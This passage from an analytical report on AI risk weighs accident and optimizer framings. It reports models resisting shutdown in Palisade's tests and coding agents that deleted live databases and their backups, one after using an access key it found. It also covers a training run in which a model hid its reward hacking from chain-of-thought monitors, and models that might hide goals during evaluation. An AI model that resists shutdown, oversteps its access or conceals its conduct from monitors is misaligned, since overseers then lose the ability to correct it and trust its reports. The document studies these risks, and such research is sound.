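Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different cases. In the earlier example, suppose the third safeguard is replaced with a worse one that misses one case in five but fails independently of the others. The share of dangerous cases that gets through then falls from 5.1 percent to about 1.2 percent.

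Their analysis, which they call exploratory, consists of reasoned judgements. It gives no measured failure rates, so its results can't be used in the calculation above. It is also inconsistent in places. According to the summary table, deceptive alignment and collusion are not problems for *iterated amplification*, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, but the text describes both as possible.

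Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and other controls that work around a model rather than changing its training. Some of these may fail in different cases. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's robot safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese and includes physical and operational layers as well as semantic ones. A limit on how hard a robot arm can push should still work when the model misinterprets a sentence.

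Overlapping failures do not by themselves favour the optimizer framing. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, institutions that share models or infrastructure may suffer correlated failures, even if no system is looking for a way past the safeguards. If engineers can trace the overlap to a shared part and remove it, the accident framing explains it well. An overlap that grows as the system becomes more capable, or as training pushes against the safeguards, would be better evidence for the optimizer framing.

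### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. In Thorstad's summary of the results for 13 models, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

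Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When Palisade added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, its resistance was 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent when Palisade gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's resistance to shutdown from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade varied both the instruction's wording and where it appeared, which may explain the difference.

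Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the models were confused because the original instructions told them both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. The team wrote a version that gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 trials, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. The models also complied when the team told them that a newer model would replace them.

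In another version, the shutdown request came only after the model had finished its problems, and again every model complied. In the original test, Gemini had often written in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the results pointed to accident risk more than to misalignment.

These results are good evidence against a strong survival instinct, but the optimizer framing does not depend on one. The reasoning behind Omohundro's chess robot predicts that a model will resist while it has problems left to solve and comply once it has finished, which is what happened. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance mainly to a drive to complete the task. The two groups largely agree about the cause but disagree about how worrying it is.

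Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but does not think this shows that future models would resist when their actions were leading to catastrophe. The test was one study of one task and involved no significant harm. Most of the resistance that remained after Palisade's first instruction came from Grok 4, and DeepMind's clearer wording eliminated resistance in the models the team tested.

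Thorstad's point about Grok 4 is only partly reassuring. Before Palisade added any instruction to comply, the three most capable models resisted most, as the optimizer framing would suggest. But three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ from the other ten in ways other than capability.

Work in 2026 has not settled the matter. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the goal's importance. The team added that businesses almost never use such emphasis in their prompts. But the computer scientist Dawn Song told the magazine that her team had seen models protect *other* models from shutdown without any such emphasis. If her result holds up, emphatic instructions can't be the whole explanation.

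The optimizer framing would gain support if a model resisted shutdown even though it could correctly state that allowing shutdown took priority, especially if its goal came from training and not from the prompt. Confusion would better explain the resistance if one general instruction to defer to people ended it in many unfamiliar settings.

### Agents that deleted databases

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model was working on a routine task at a startup called PocketOS. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used the key to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent then apologized.

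Three months later Claude Opus 5 destroyed another live database after mistaking it for a test version. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov's (2026) account is titled after the agent's message, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

The July case fits the accident framing well. The agent was wrong about which database it was using, and if it had been right, the deletion would probably have done little harm. Better labels or a better check might have prevented the deletion.

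The PocketOS case is harder to classify. The agent used a key it happened to find, which looks like optimization because it gained access in roughly the way Bostrom expected of capable agents, though on a tiny scale. But deleting the database and its backups looks like a blunder, since it did not obviously help with a routine task.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, because a language model can write a fluent confession whatever caused the damage. Investigators would do better to examine what the agent had read and done beforehand. If the log showed that the agent knew the database was live and deleted it as the quickest way past a problem, the optimizer framing would fit. Investigators could also repeat the task on a copy of the system, with the database clearly marked as live. If the agent then left it alone every time, ignorance would be the more likely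 cause.

Both cases also show how safeguards can fail together for ordinary reasons. A backup is useful only if whatever destroys the original cannot also destroy the backup, and at PocketOS one agent had access to both. Antipov treats the July case as a lesson in the consequences of unlimited permissions. Limiting permissions would have helped whether the agents were confused or determined.

### A penalty on written reasoning

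Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) affect this written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent during the run, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

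*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61 percent refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

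A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start (about 11 silent and 89 open), there would be 126 at the end (about 46 silent and 80 open). Silent hacks would have quadrupled, and open ones would have fallen by only a tenth, far less than the drop in hacking-related terms suggests.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such language. That comparison covers only what the model wrote. It doesn't show how much of the increase in hacking came from the penalty, since models may learn to hack more during training anyway.

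Engineers applied the penalty where they had not meant to, which was an accident in the everyday sense, and a more careful check of the training setup might have caught it. The model's behavior, however, was a response to optimization pressure. Training discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, so it mentioned them less, but the incentive to take them remained. More effective training with the same misplaced penalty would presumably have made the model mention them even less.

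Training may stop a model from mentioning hacks in its reasoning simply by making certain words rarer, without the model trying to hide anything. Researchers could check when the model leaves hacks out. If it stopped mentioning them everywhere, even where mentioning them carried no penalty, a learned habit would explain the omission. The optimizer framing would gain much more support if the model discussed hacks freely when it had evidence that nobody was scoring its reasoning, and concealed them when it had evidence that somebody was.

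*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a related effect from a different penalty, one for drifting far from an earlier version of the model. Models trained with this penalty learned to hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. But models trained without it showed broader misbehaviour more often, so misleading reasoning is not a reliable sign of how badly a model will behave in other ways.

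Google now cites its own error as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. Avoiding that error may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI research on two abilities that could make it less informative: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what the written steps contain. Models that predict text better can do more without written steps, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over the steps they do write. The measures of both abilities are imperfect, but together they suggest that monitoring will become harder as models become more capable, which would simultaneously weaken all safeguards that depend on readable reasoning.

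The trend is uneven, however. According to Cheng, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures this control did not yet exist.

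## Do AI systems fail randomly or consistently?

Even if a model's written reasoning comes to reveal less about what it is doing, researchers can still give it the same task many times and compare the results. A model that pursues a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, while a confused or unreliable model may fail in many different ways. The most direct attempt to measure this difference developed from an informal survey.

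### The hot mess theory

The usual argument about misaligned superintelligence assumes that a more intelligent machine will also be more *coherent*, meaning that its behaviour will fit one consistent set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, doubted this because people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue contradictory goals and sabotage themselves. He proposed instead that smarter agents tend to be more of a "hot mess".

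Since neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed measure, he asked 14 scientists he knew for their judgement. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each category, the second group generally ranked the entries that the first group considered smarter as less coherent.

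The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and pointed out how it could mislead. People may judge a clever agent incoherent only because they can't follow its plans. A less coherent agent may also be more effective, since an agent's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, an agent with 100 units of ability that applies 30 percent of them coherently has an effective ability of 30, compared with 9 for an agent with 10 units that applies 90 percent.

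This last possibility considerably weakens the reassuring conclusion. In the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader spelled out a premise the argument seemed to need, that an agent can harm another only if it is the more coherent of the two. The survey's results count against this premise. The raters judged smarter creatures less coherent than simpler ones, and people have driven many simpler creatures to extinction.

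### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that tested AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard distinction from statistics. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has *bias*. A scale that gives a different reading each time someone steps on it has *variance*. Both contribute to the total error:

error = bias² + variance

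Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, when a model makes the same error every time, to 1, when all the error comes from variation between attempts.

For example, on a multiple-choice question with four options, the right answer can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0) and each of the model's answers in the same form. The error of one attempt is the sum of the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one, so a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2.

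Suppose a model always picks the same wrong answer. Its squared bias is 2, its variance is 0, and its error-incoherence is therefore 0.

Now suppose that a second model picks the right answer 4 times in 10 and each wrong answer twice. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which gives

bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48

The model is wrong 6 times in 10, so its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The variance is the remaining 0.72, and the error-incoherence is 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6.

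Hägele and colleagues used a version of this calculation based on logarithms for most of their main results. They found the same general pattern with squared errors.

### What the experiments found

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. It did the research in the summer of 2025, so these models are well behind the current ones. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. They also tried to fix bugs in real software (SWE-Bench) and answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being switched off. The team collected at least 30 samples from each model on each question or task.

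The clearest result was that, on every kind of task, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this pattern. To check, the team divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

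This comparison rules out differences in question difficulty as an explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A long chain of plausible steps can end at more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. A model may also reason for longer because it is already struggling with the question. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that unusually long reasoning is partly a result of the model's difficulty with the question.

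Model size had no such consistent effect. The team sorted questions into groups by how long a large Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. On the easier MMLU questions, larger models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest group, their errors were more incoherent, because variance fell more slowly than bias as model size increased. Incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

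The team also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, which allowed a more controlled test. The task was to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where *x* is the current position, *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* sets the bowl's shape. This bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others. A hand-written program moved downhill in short steps of fixed length and produced 20,000 paths. The models, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the program's next step. They then had to find their own way down from new starting points, with each step depending on the ones before.

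Larger models got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as learning the right target before learning to pursue it reliably, which would be good news if it also held for larger systems. But the variance here differs from the variance in the exam questions. The small models always took the step they rated most likely, so the variance was between paths from different starting points, not between repeated attempts at the same problem.

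Finally, the team tried *ensembling*, or averaging several answers to the same question. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* and left the bias unchanged. If the second model in the worked example averaged 10 answers, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.072 and its error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.13. Averaging would not help the first model, which gives the same wrong answer every time. Hägele and colleagues also call the method impractical for irreversible actions. For example, it would be little use to an agent that deletes a database on its first attempt.

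"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that a future AI system's failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals it was never trained to pursue. The paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### A larger share of a smaller error

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the total error is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model whose errors are tiny but whose variance is a thousand times its bias. The model would score almost 1, but according to the essay, that is no reason to conclude that it would not pursue goals contrary to people's interests.

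One of the paper's researchers replied in the comments that this would still be a much better position. If such a model pursued an unwanted goal, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time, which would make a coordinated takeover harder. This would be less reassuring where one bad action is enough to cause a disaster.

A more damaging criticism came in October 2026. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, examined the logarithmic measure behind the results on model size. They found that when a model gives single-letter answers, the score over a set of questions is roughly

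(share of attempts that differ from the model's usual answer) / (share of attempts that are wrong)

A question that a model always gets wrong adds to the denominator of this fraction but not to the numerator. As a model learns to answer such questions, its score therefore tends to rise, even if its answers have become more consistent. Two invented models show the size of the effect. Each sometimes gives a wrong answer to questions it usually gets right.

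| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, out of 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 50 | 90 |
| How often it slips on those | 20% | 10% |
| Slips per 100 attempts | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong answers per 100 attempts | 60 | 19 |
| Approximate error-incoherence | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The strong model is more accurate and makes mistakes half as often on questions it can answer, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high.

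Graham and colleagues ran invented answers through the original team's code to show the same problem. A model that gave the right answer 8 times out of 9 had an error-incoherence score of 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer 8 times and the right one once scored 0.125. Using squared errors reduces the distortion only slightly, giving scores of about 0.89 and 0.11. On a single question with two options, the squared-error version of error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy if the model makes at least one mistake.

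They then applied four more familiar measures to the original data: the spread of a model's answers (entropy), how often two attempts disagreed, how often an attempt differed from the model's usual answer, and how often a model failed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

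The larger models were more consistent, although in some families a larger share of their remaining errors was random. The amount of inconsistency matters more when deciding whether to trust a model with a task. The random share is more useful for choosing a fix, since voting across repeated attempts removes random errors but not consistent ones. Neither measure supports the stronger claim that models become more of a mess as they grow.

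This criticism applies less to the result about reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the longer and shorter halves of the attempts, so a difference in accuracy cannot easily explain why the longer half was more incoherent. Across questions, models were less accurate where they reasoned longer. That would tend to lower the incoherence score, but the score rose. One commenter on the critical essay found this result unsurprising because people and machines make more mistakes on complicated tasks, and the commenter saw no particular reason for consistent misalignment to increase at the same rate.

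### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents. However, a system can also fail consistently because it lacks an ability or a piece of information. In the experiment with the bowl, the smallest models stalled partway down because they could not follow the path, and much of their failure counted as bias. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that these models were not misaligned in any sense that matters for safety, since they did not tend to aim for somewhere else.

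The grid agent without the maintenance record and the one whose reward ignores the weak line will both overload that line every time they face the same situation, so both have an error-incoherence of 0. The computer at the English chemical plant, which held the cooling water flow fixed as programmed, would also have done the same thing on every run. Many of the accidents that safety engineers study would therefore count as bias, so low error-incoherence is not enough to support the optimizer framing.

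A high error-incoherence score can be just as ambiguous. One commenter pointed out that in many games the best strategy is partly random. A good poker player sometimes bluffs with a weak hand and sometimes folds it, because opponents would exploit a predictable choice. Error-incoherence counts this variation as noise if it compares each move with a single correct one.

Random-looking errors may also have several causes that need different fixes. An agent might lose track of a safety instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or take a risky step without looking up a fact it could have found with one search. It might also have all the relevant information but resolve a conflict between two instructions differently from one attempt to the next. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the failed tasks. If a reminder just before the decision prevents the error, the agent had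 probably lost track of the instruction. If a prompt to gather more information prevents it, the agent probably hadn't looked up what it needed. Researchers would have more reason to be suspicious of errors that persist despite both changes.

Another commenter gave the best reason for taking the measure seriously despite these problems. Many people who fear misaligned AI expect systems to become good at achieving goals in general before they acquire the right ones. Such a system would still be able to pursue its goals in an unfamiliar situation, so its failures there should be competent and consistent. Scattered failures would be some evidence against this picture. The commenter considered this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right because so many consistent failures have innocent causes.

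### Goals that repeated questions may not reveal

Researchers need to know the right answer to calculate bias, so Hägele and colleagues used exam questions, software tests and other tasks with a definite target. They acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

The critical essay's author objected that the paper rules out deceptive models by assumption. The researcher who replied disagreed, because a scheming model that consistently causes an unwanted outcome fits the definition of bias exactly. That is true once the model acts on its scheme. But as the essay's author wrote to another commenter, such a model could look friendly and "incoherent" while researchers were measuring it. If it answered exam questions honestly and waited for a better opportunity, the test would record only its ordinary mistakes.

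The test also compares separate attempts and does not measure how purposeful the model is within each one. In Palisade's shutdown experiment, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 2 percent of trials when its instructions told it to comply. If compliance counts as the right answer, its error-incoherence by the squared-error method is 0.98, which Hägele and colleagues would class as almost entirely random failure. Yet in each of those trials the model kept itself running when it should have stopped, and one such trial might be enough to cause harm in a more dangerous setting.

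A system could in principle pick a different wrong aim on every run and pursue it well until the end. One commenter doubted that this would be stable, because a system that chooses its aim so loosely could easily lose it halfway through a long task. That is a reasonable guess, and researchers could test it by checking whether the errors within one long run all push in the same direction. A researcher on the team acknowledged that they had not studied this kind of consistency.

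The same researcher agreed that calling the measure "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact description. The team then revised its blog post, renaming the measure "error incoherence" throughout. It replaced a heading that said scale does not imply "supercoherence" with the narrower claim that scale does not imply more coherent *errors*. It also added the word "natively" to soften its flat contrast between language models and optimizers, and added its warning about hidden objectives. A second comment contained an apology for the first version of the post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and a defense of the paper.

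The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* now describes the effect of model size as "task and experiment dependent", but still predicts that future AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments don't fully support this prediction, because they could not have detected a goal that a model had reason to hide.

### Later models

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, with a method of their own. They argue that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous, as the original shutdown instructions were, or because it has no preference between the options. In an earlier experiment, models gave varying answers when researchers made them choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

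They therefore wrote 175 short questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious answer. One asks whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. They put each question to each model 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into positions, no two of which a single speaker could sincerely hold at once. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, they kept to a single position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions.

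The results were very different for models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The model trained on insecure code, a standard example of emergent misalignment, took about 2.4 positions per question. When the team asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. When they asked whether it had goals its developers had not intended, one answer claimed it wanted as much power as possible and another claimed it wanted to make the world a better place.

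This matters for the optimizer framing because researchers often use such models as stand-ins for dangerous AI. The insecure-code model misbehaves in many areas but does not appear to pursue one stable goal across them. Some of its inconsistency may come from damage done by the extra training, since its score on a school mathematics test fell from 94 to 78 percent. Other specially trained models contradicted themselves without a similar drop in score. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the training data of two politically slanted models, the contradictions fell to the normal level, but they ran only a few such trials.

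Their questions were short and involved no long tasks, so the good results for current models do not contradict the finding about reasoning length. They also chose questions that developers already train models to answer in a particular way, and they warn that a model with a low score may still be incoherent.

Results for agents are less reassuring. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that larger models were generally safer, more robust and better at judging their own confidence, but often less consistent between runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in different orders. The paper connects this inconsistency with the gap between succeeding at least once in several attempts and succeeding every time. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in five, but will succeed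 on all five only about a third of the time.

There is also evidence that reasoning makes wrong answers *more* alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured "collision", which is higher when a model's wrong attempts give the same answer. The paper predicted that on a set of mathematics problems, reasoning models would score above 0.45 and other models below it, and all eight models it checked did so. Two similar predictions, for one model on other sets of questions, narrowly failed. If the result holds more widely, voting between attempts would be less reliable, because attempts that share an error can outvote the right answer.

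This does not directly contradict Hägele and colleagues, who compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning rather than models that reason with models that don't. Reasoning might make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, even if its answers vary more on the attempts where it reasons for unusually long. But the finding means that nobody can assume more reasoning will turn consistent errors into random ones.

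### When the training objective is wrong

The most important limitation for the optimizer framing is one that the original team raised. Its paper divides bias into two parts:

bias = bias from learning + bias from specification

The first part is the average gap between what a model does and what its training objective rewards. The second is the gap between what the objective rewards and what the developers wanted. They correspond roughly to failures of inner and outer alignment.

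The researchers believed that bias from a badly specified objective was negligible in their tasks. That is plausible, since an exam question has a right answer and a marking scheme that rewards it. But it means the study measured how models fail when the objective is sound, while the optimizer framing is largely about flawed objectives. The researchers worry that this bias could come to dominate the error when developers specify the objective badly, because variance and the bias from learning should both shrink towards zero as models improve.

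An invented example shows how this could happen after errors had seemed to be growing more random. The flaw in the objective stays at 0.2 throughout, and the two biases push in the same direction.

| | Bias from learning | Bias from specification | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| Better model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
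| Strong model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Error-incoherence rises from the first model to the second, but in the strong model four-fifths of the error comes from the flawed objective. Someone who compared only the first two models might therefore expect incoherence to keep rising. The total error is still much lower in the strong model, as the accident framing would predict. The outcome would get worse only if a more capable model also exploited the flaw more fully, as the system that divides the grid's budget does.

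That system receives a reward only for delivering power. A weak version might divide the money differently on each attempt and sometimes pay for maintenance by chance. A version that had mastered the task would spend all 10 units on power every time, so averaging its decisions over many attempts would give the same budget.

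## How each framing sets research priorities

When a system makes the same bad choice on every attempt, its operators still have to decide whether to work on its reward or on its data and skills. AI companies and research funders face the same decision with much larger budgets, and some have published the reasons for their choices.

### Two early agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, built its research on the optimizer framing. In its 2014 technical agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked how to make an agent reliably pursue the goal it is given, how to specify a good goal, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers discover they got the goal wrong.

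Much of the work was mathematical. One problem was how an agent should judge the probability of a mathematical claim that it has not had time to prove. Standard probability theory is little help, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Another problem was how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot predict in detail. Researchers could study these questions without a working AI system, and in 2014 no system came close to the kind that worried MIRI.

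Two years later Amodei and colleagues, who shared MIRI's concern about wrong objectives, chose five problems that researchers could study experimentally in existing learning systems. A theory of ideal agents might take decades to prove useful, if it ever did.

The two approaches soon overlapped. Later in 2016, MIRI published a second agenda, by Jessica Taylor and colleagues, about machine-learning systems. The research problems it listed included limiting a system's side effects and helping overseers judge the system's work. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to about that time and cite this agenda as one of the earliest uses.

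A framing alone does not determine a research agenda. Both groups thought a wrong objective could be dangerous, but they disagreed about what anyone could usefully study before dangerous systems existed. Expectations about timing still matter. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that a company could quickly add to its current training. They describe "agent foundations", the kind of theory MIRI pursued, as a worthwhile longer-term bet.

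### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues sort harm from AI by what drives it, because different drivers call for different defences.

| Area | Main driver of the harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | The user is an adversary. | Work on it: keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. |
| **Misalignment** | The AI system is an adversary. | Work on it: train the system to pursue the intended goal, and limit the damage if that fails. |
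| **Mistakes** | The real world is complicated. | Leave it out: rely on ordinary safety engineering. |
| **Structural risks** | Incentives, culture and interactions among many actors. | Leave it out: each risk needs its own solution, often new norms or institutions. |

The plan covers only *severe* harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. A fatal crash by a self-driving car does not qualify, since human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. For most risks, Shah and colleagues would release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. They reject this approach for severe harm because the first incident could do too much damage. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to use theory to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

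Shah and colleagues justify leaving out mistakes by arguing that they are easier to guard against, since no adversary is searching for weak points in the safeguards. Where attackers are likely, engineers already need defences against deliberate harm, and those defences should stop accidental harm too. Elsewhere, testing and similar practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect these practices to work about as well on mistakes by AI. They admit that this record looks good partly because the bar for severe harm is so high.

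Researchers who favor the optimizer framing also consider how many people are already working on each problem. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable systems should make fewer of them, and many people are already trying to make AI more capable. An extra safety researcher would probably contribute more by working on other risks.

They name two settings in which a mistake could still do severe harm. One is research, where an AI system might invent something catastrophic without realizing it. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, which such a system might have developed if scientists had not already warned of the dangers. The other is the military, where competition could push a country to use AI even when the stakes are extreme. They mainly advise keeping AI out of such situations, and they cite the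 agreement between American and Chinese leaders that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In research on misalignment, by contrast, the first defence is better training. This requires people to judge work that may be beyond their understanding. A spectator might have similar trouble rating a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. One proposal is to have two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers.

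In the second line of defence, engineers assume that the training failed and treat the model as an employee who may be disloyal. They limit its access, log everything it does and use monitors that pass suspicious cases to monitors that cost more to run. A company that feared only mistakes would want some of these measures too, but it would have no reason to worry, as Shah and colleagues do, that an AI monitor might deliberately cover for the system it is watching.

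The value of this second line depends on how likely an adversarial AI is. Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system hides a long-term goal of its own, and they break its likelihood into three parts. They think it very likely that more capable models will learn to plan. They also think training will probably reward some unwanted goal, because flawed specifications are so common. They are least sure that models will generalize from training to undesirable *long-term* goals, which they rate as "very unlikely to plausible". As of 2025, they had seen models learn wrong goals, but not long-term ones.

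The decision to prioritize misalignment over mistakes therefore rests on judgement about both. Shah and colleagues give no probability of a severe mistake to compare with this range. Their choice is easier to defend as a way to support neglected work than as a ranking of dangers based on measurement.

### What counts as knowing

Harm that developers did not want counts as misalignment, rather than a mistake, if the system "knew" it was causing it. Shah and colleagues use "knew" broadly, to cover any reason that lies in the system or its training. Even if the system cannot state the reason, researchers might find it with a *probe*, a small program trained to detect information in a model's internal activity.

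On this definition, a model that rejects more loan applications from minority groups can be misaligned if some part of it changes the assessment based on the applicant's protected status. An AI trader that believes its trades are legitimate can also be misaligned. If its training rewarded profit and penalized insider trading only when someone caught it, the training may have favoured a version of the system that forgets its own fraud. Shah and colleagues trace the resulting harm to that flawed feedback.

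By contrast, suppose an AI system designs a new compound that turns out to be destructive in a way the system could not have predicted. This is a mistake, because the harm comes from the chemistry and not from the system.

Shah and colleagues draw the distinction at the point where a method they call *informed oversight* stops working, which is a sensible way to divide up research. If overseers knew everything the system knew and always judged it correctly, they could catch every case of misalignment. They would still miss the destructive compound, because the system itself would not know that it was destructive.

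This report counts a failure as misalignment if it comes from the objective or the training, so an agenda focused on misalignment leaves out less than it seems to. It covers much of what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls accidents, including reward hacking, as well as the healthcare model that used cost to estimate illness. The remaining "mistakes" mostly involve systems that lack an ability or a fact, like the grid agent that didn't have the maintenance record.

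The boundary is harder to apply to a real incident. An investigator would have to establish that a model contained some information, and Shah and colleagues describe the study of models' internal workings as still quite immature. If a probe finds nothing, the model may have lacked the information, or the probe may have failed to detect it. A company could easily classify a case of misalignment as a mistake and stop investigating.

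### Perrow's objection

Perrow argues that precautions cannot prevent every accident in a complex, tightly coupled system. Anyone who agrees with him will doubt that safety engineering can handle AI mistakes.

His examples do not refute the claim about severe harm. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were serious accidents, but neither significantly harmed humanity as a whole. They do suggest another explanation for the good record, which is that precautions may have failed often but a single plant could cause only limited damage. An AI system running in thousands of places at once would not have that limit.

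Perrow's theory also exposes a gap between two of the four areas, mistakes and structural risks. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a fairly short sequence of outputs from one AI system that directly causes harm. Their detailed discussion of structural risks describes causes that build up slowly enough for people to have plenty of time to respond. The Flash Crash of 2010 fits neither description, because many trading programs interacted and did their damage within minutes. Shah and colleagues didn't intend their list to be complete, but Perrow expected trouble from this kind of fast interaction between systems. Their plan also doesn't address mistakes or structural risks.

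In practice, safety engineering helps only if companies do it, which Shah and colleagues make a condition of their argument. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt them. This supports the view that preventing mistakes requires little new science, but it weakens the assumption that someone is already dealing with them.

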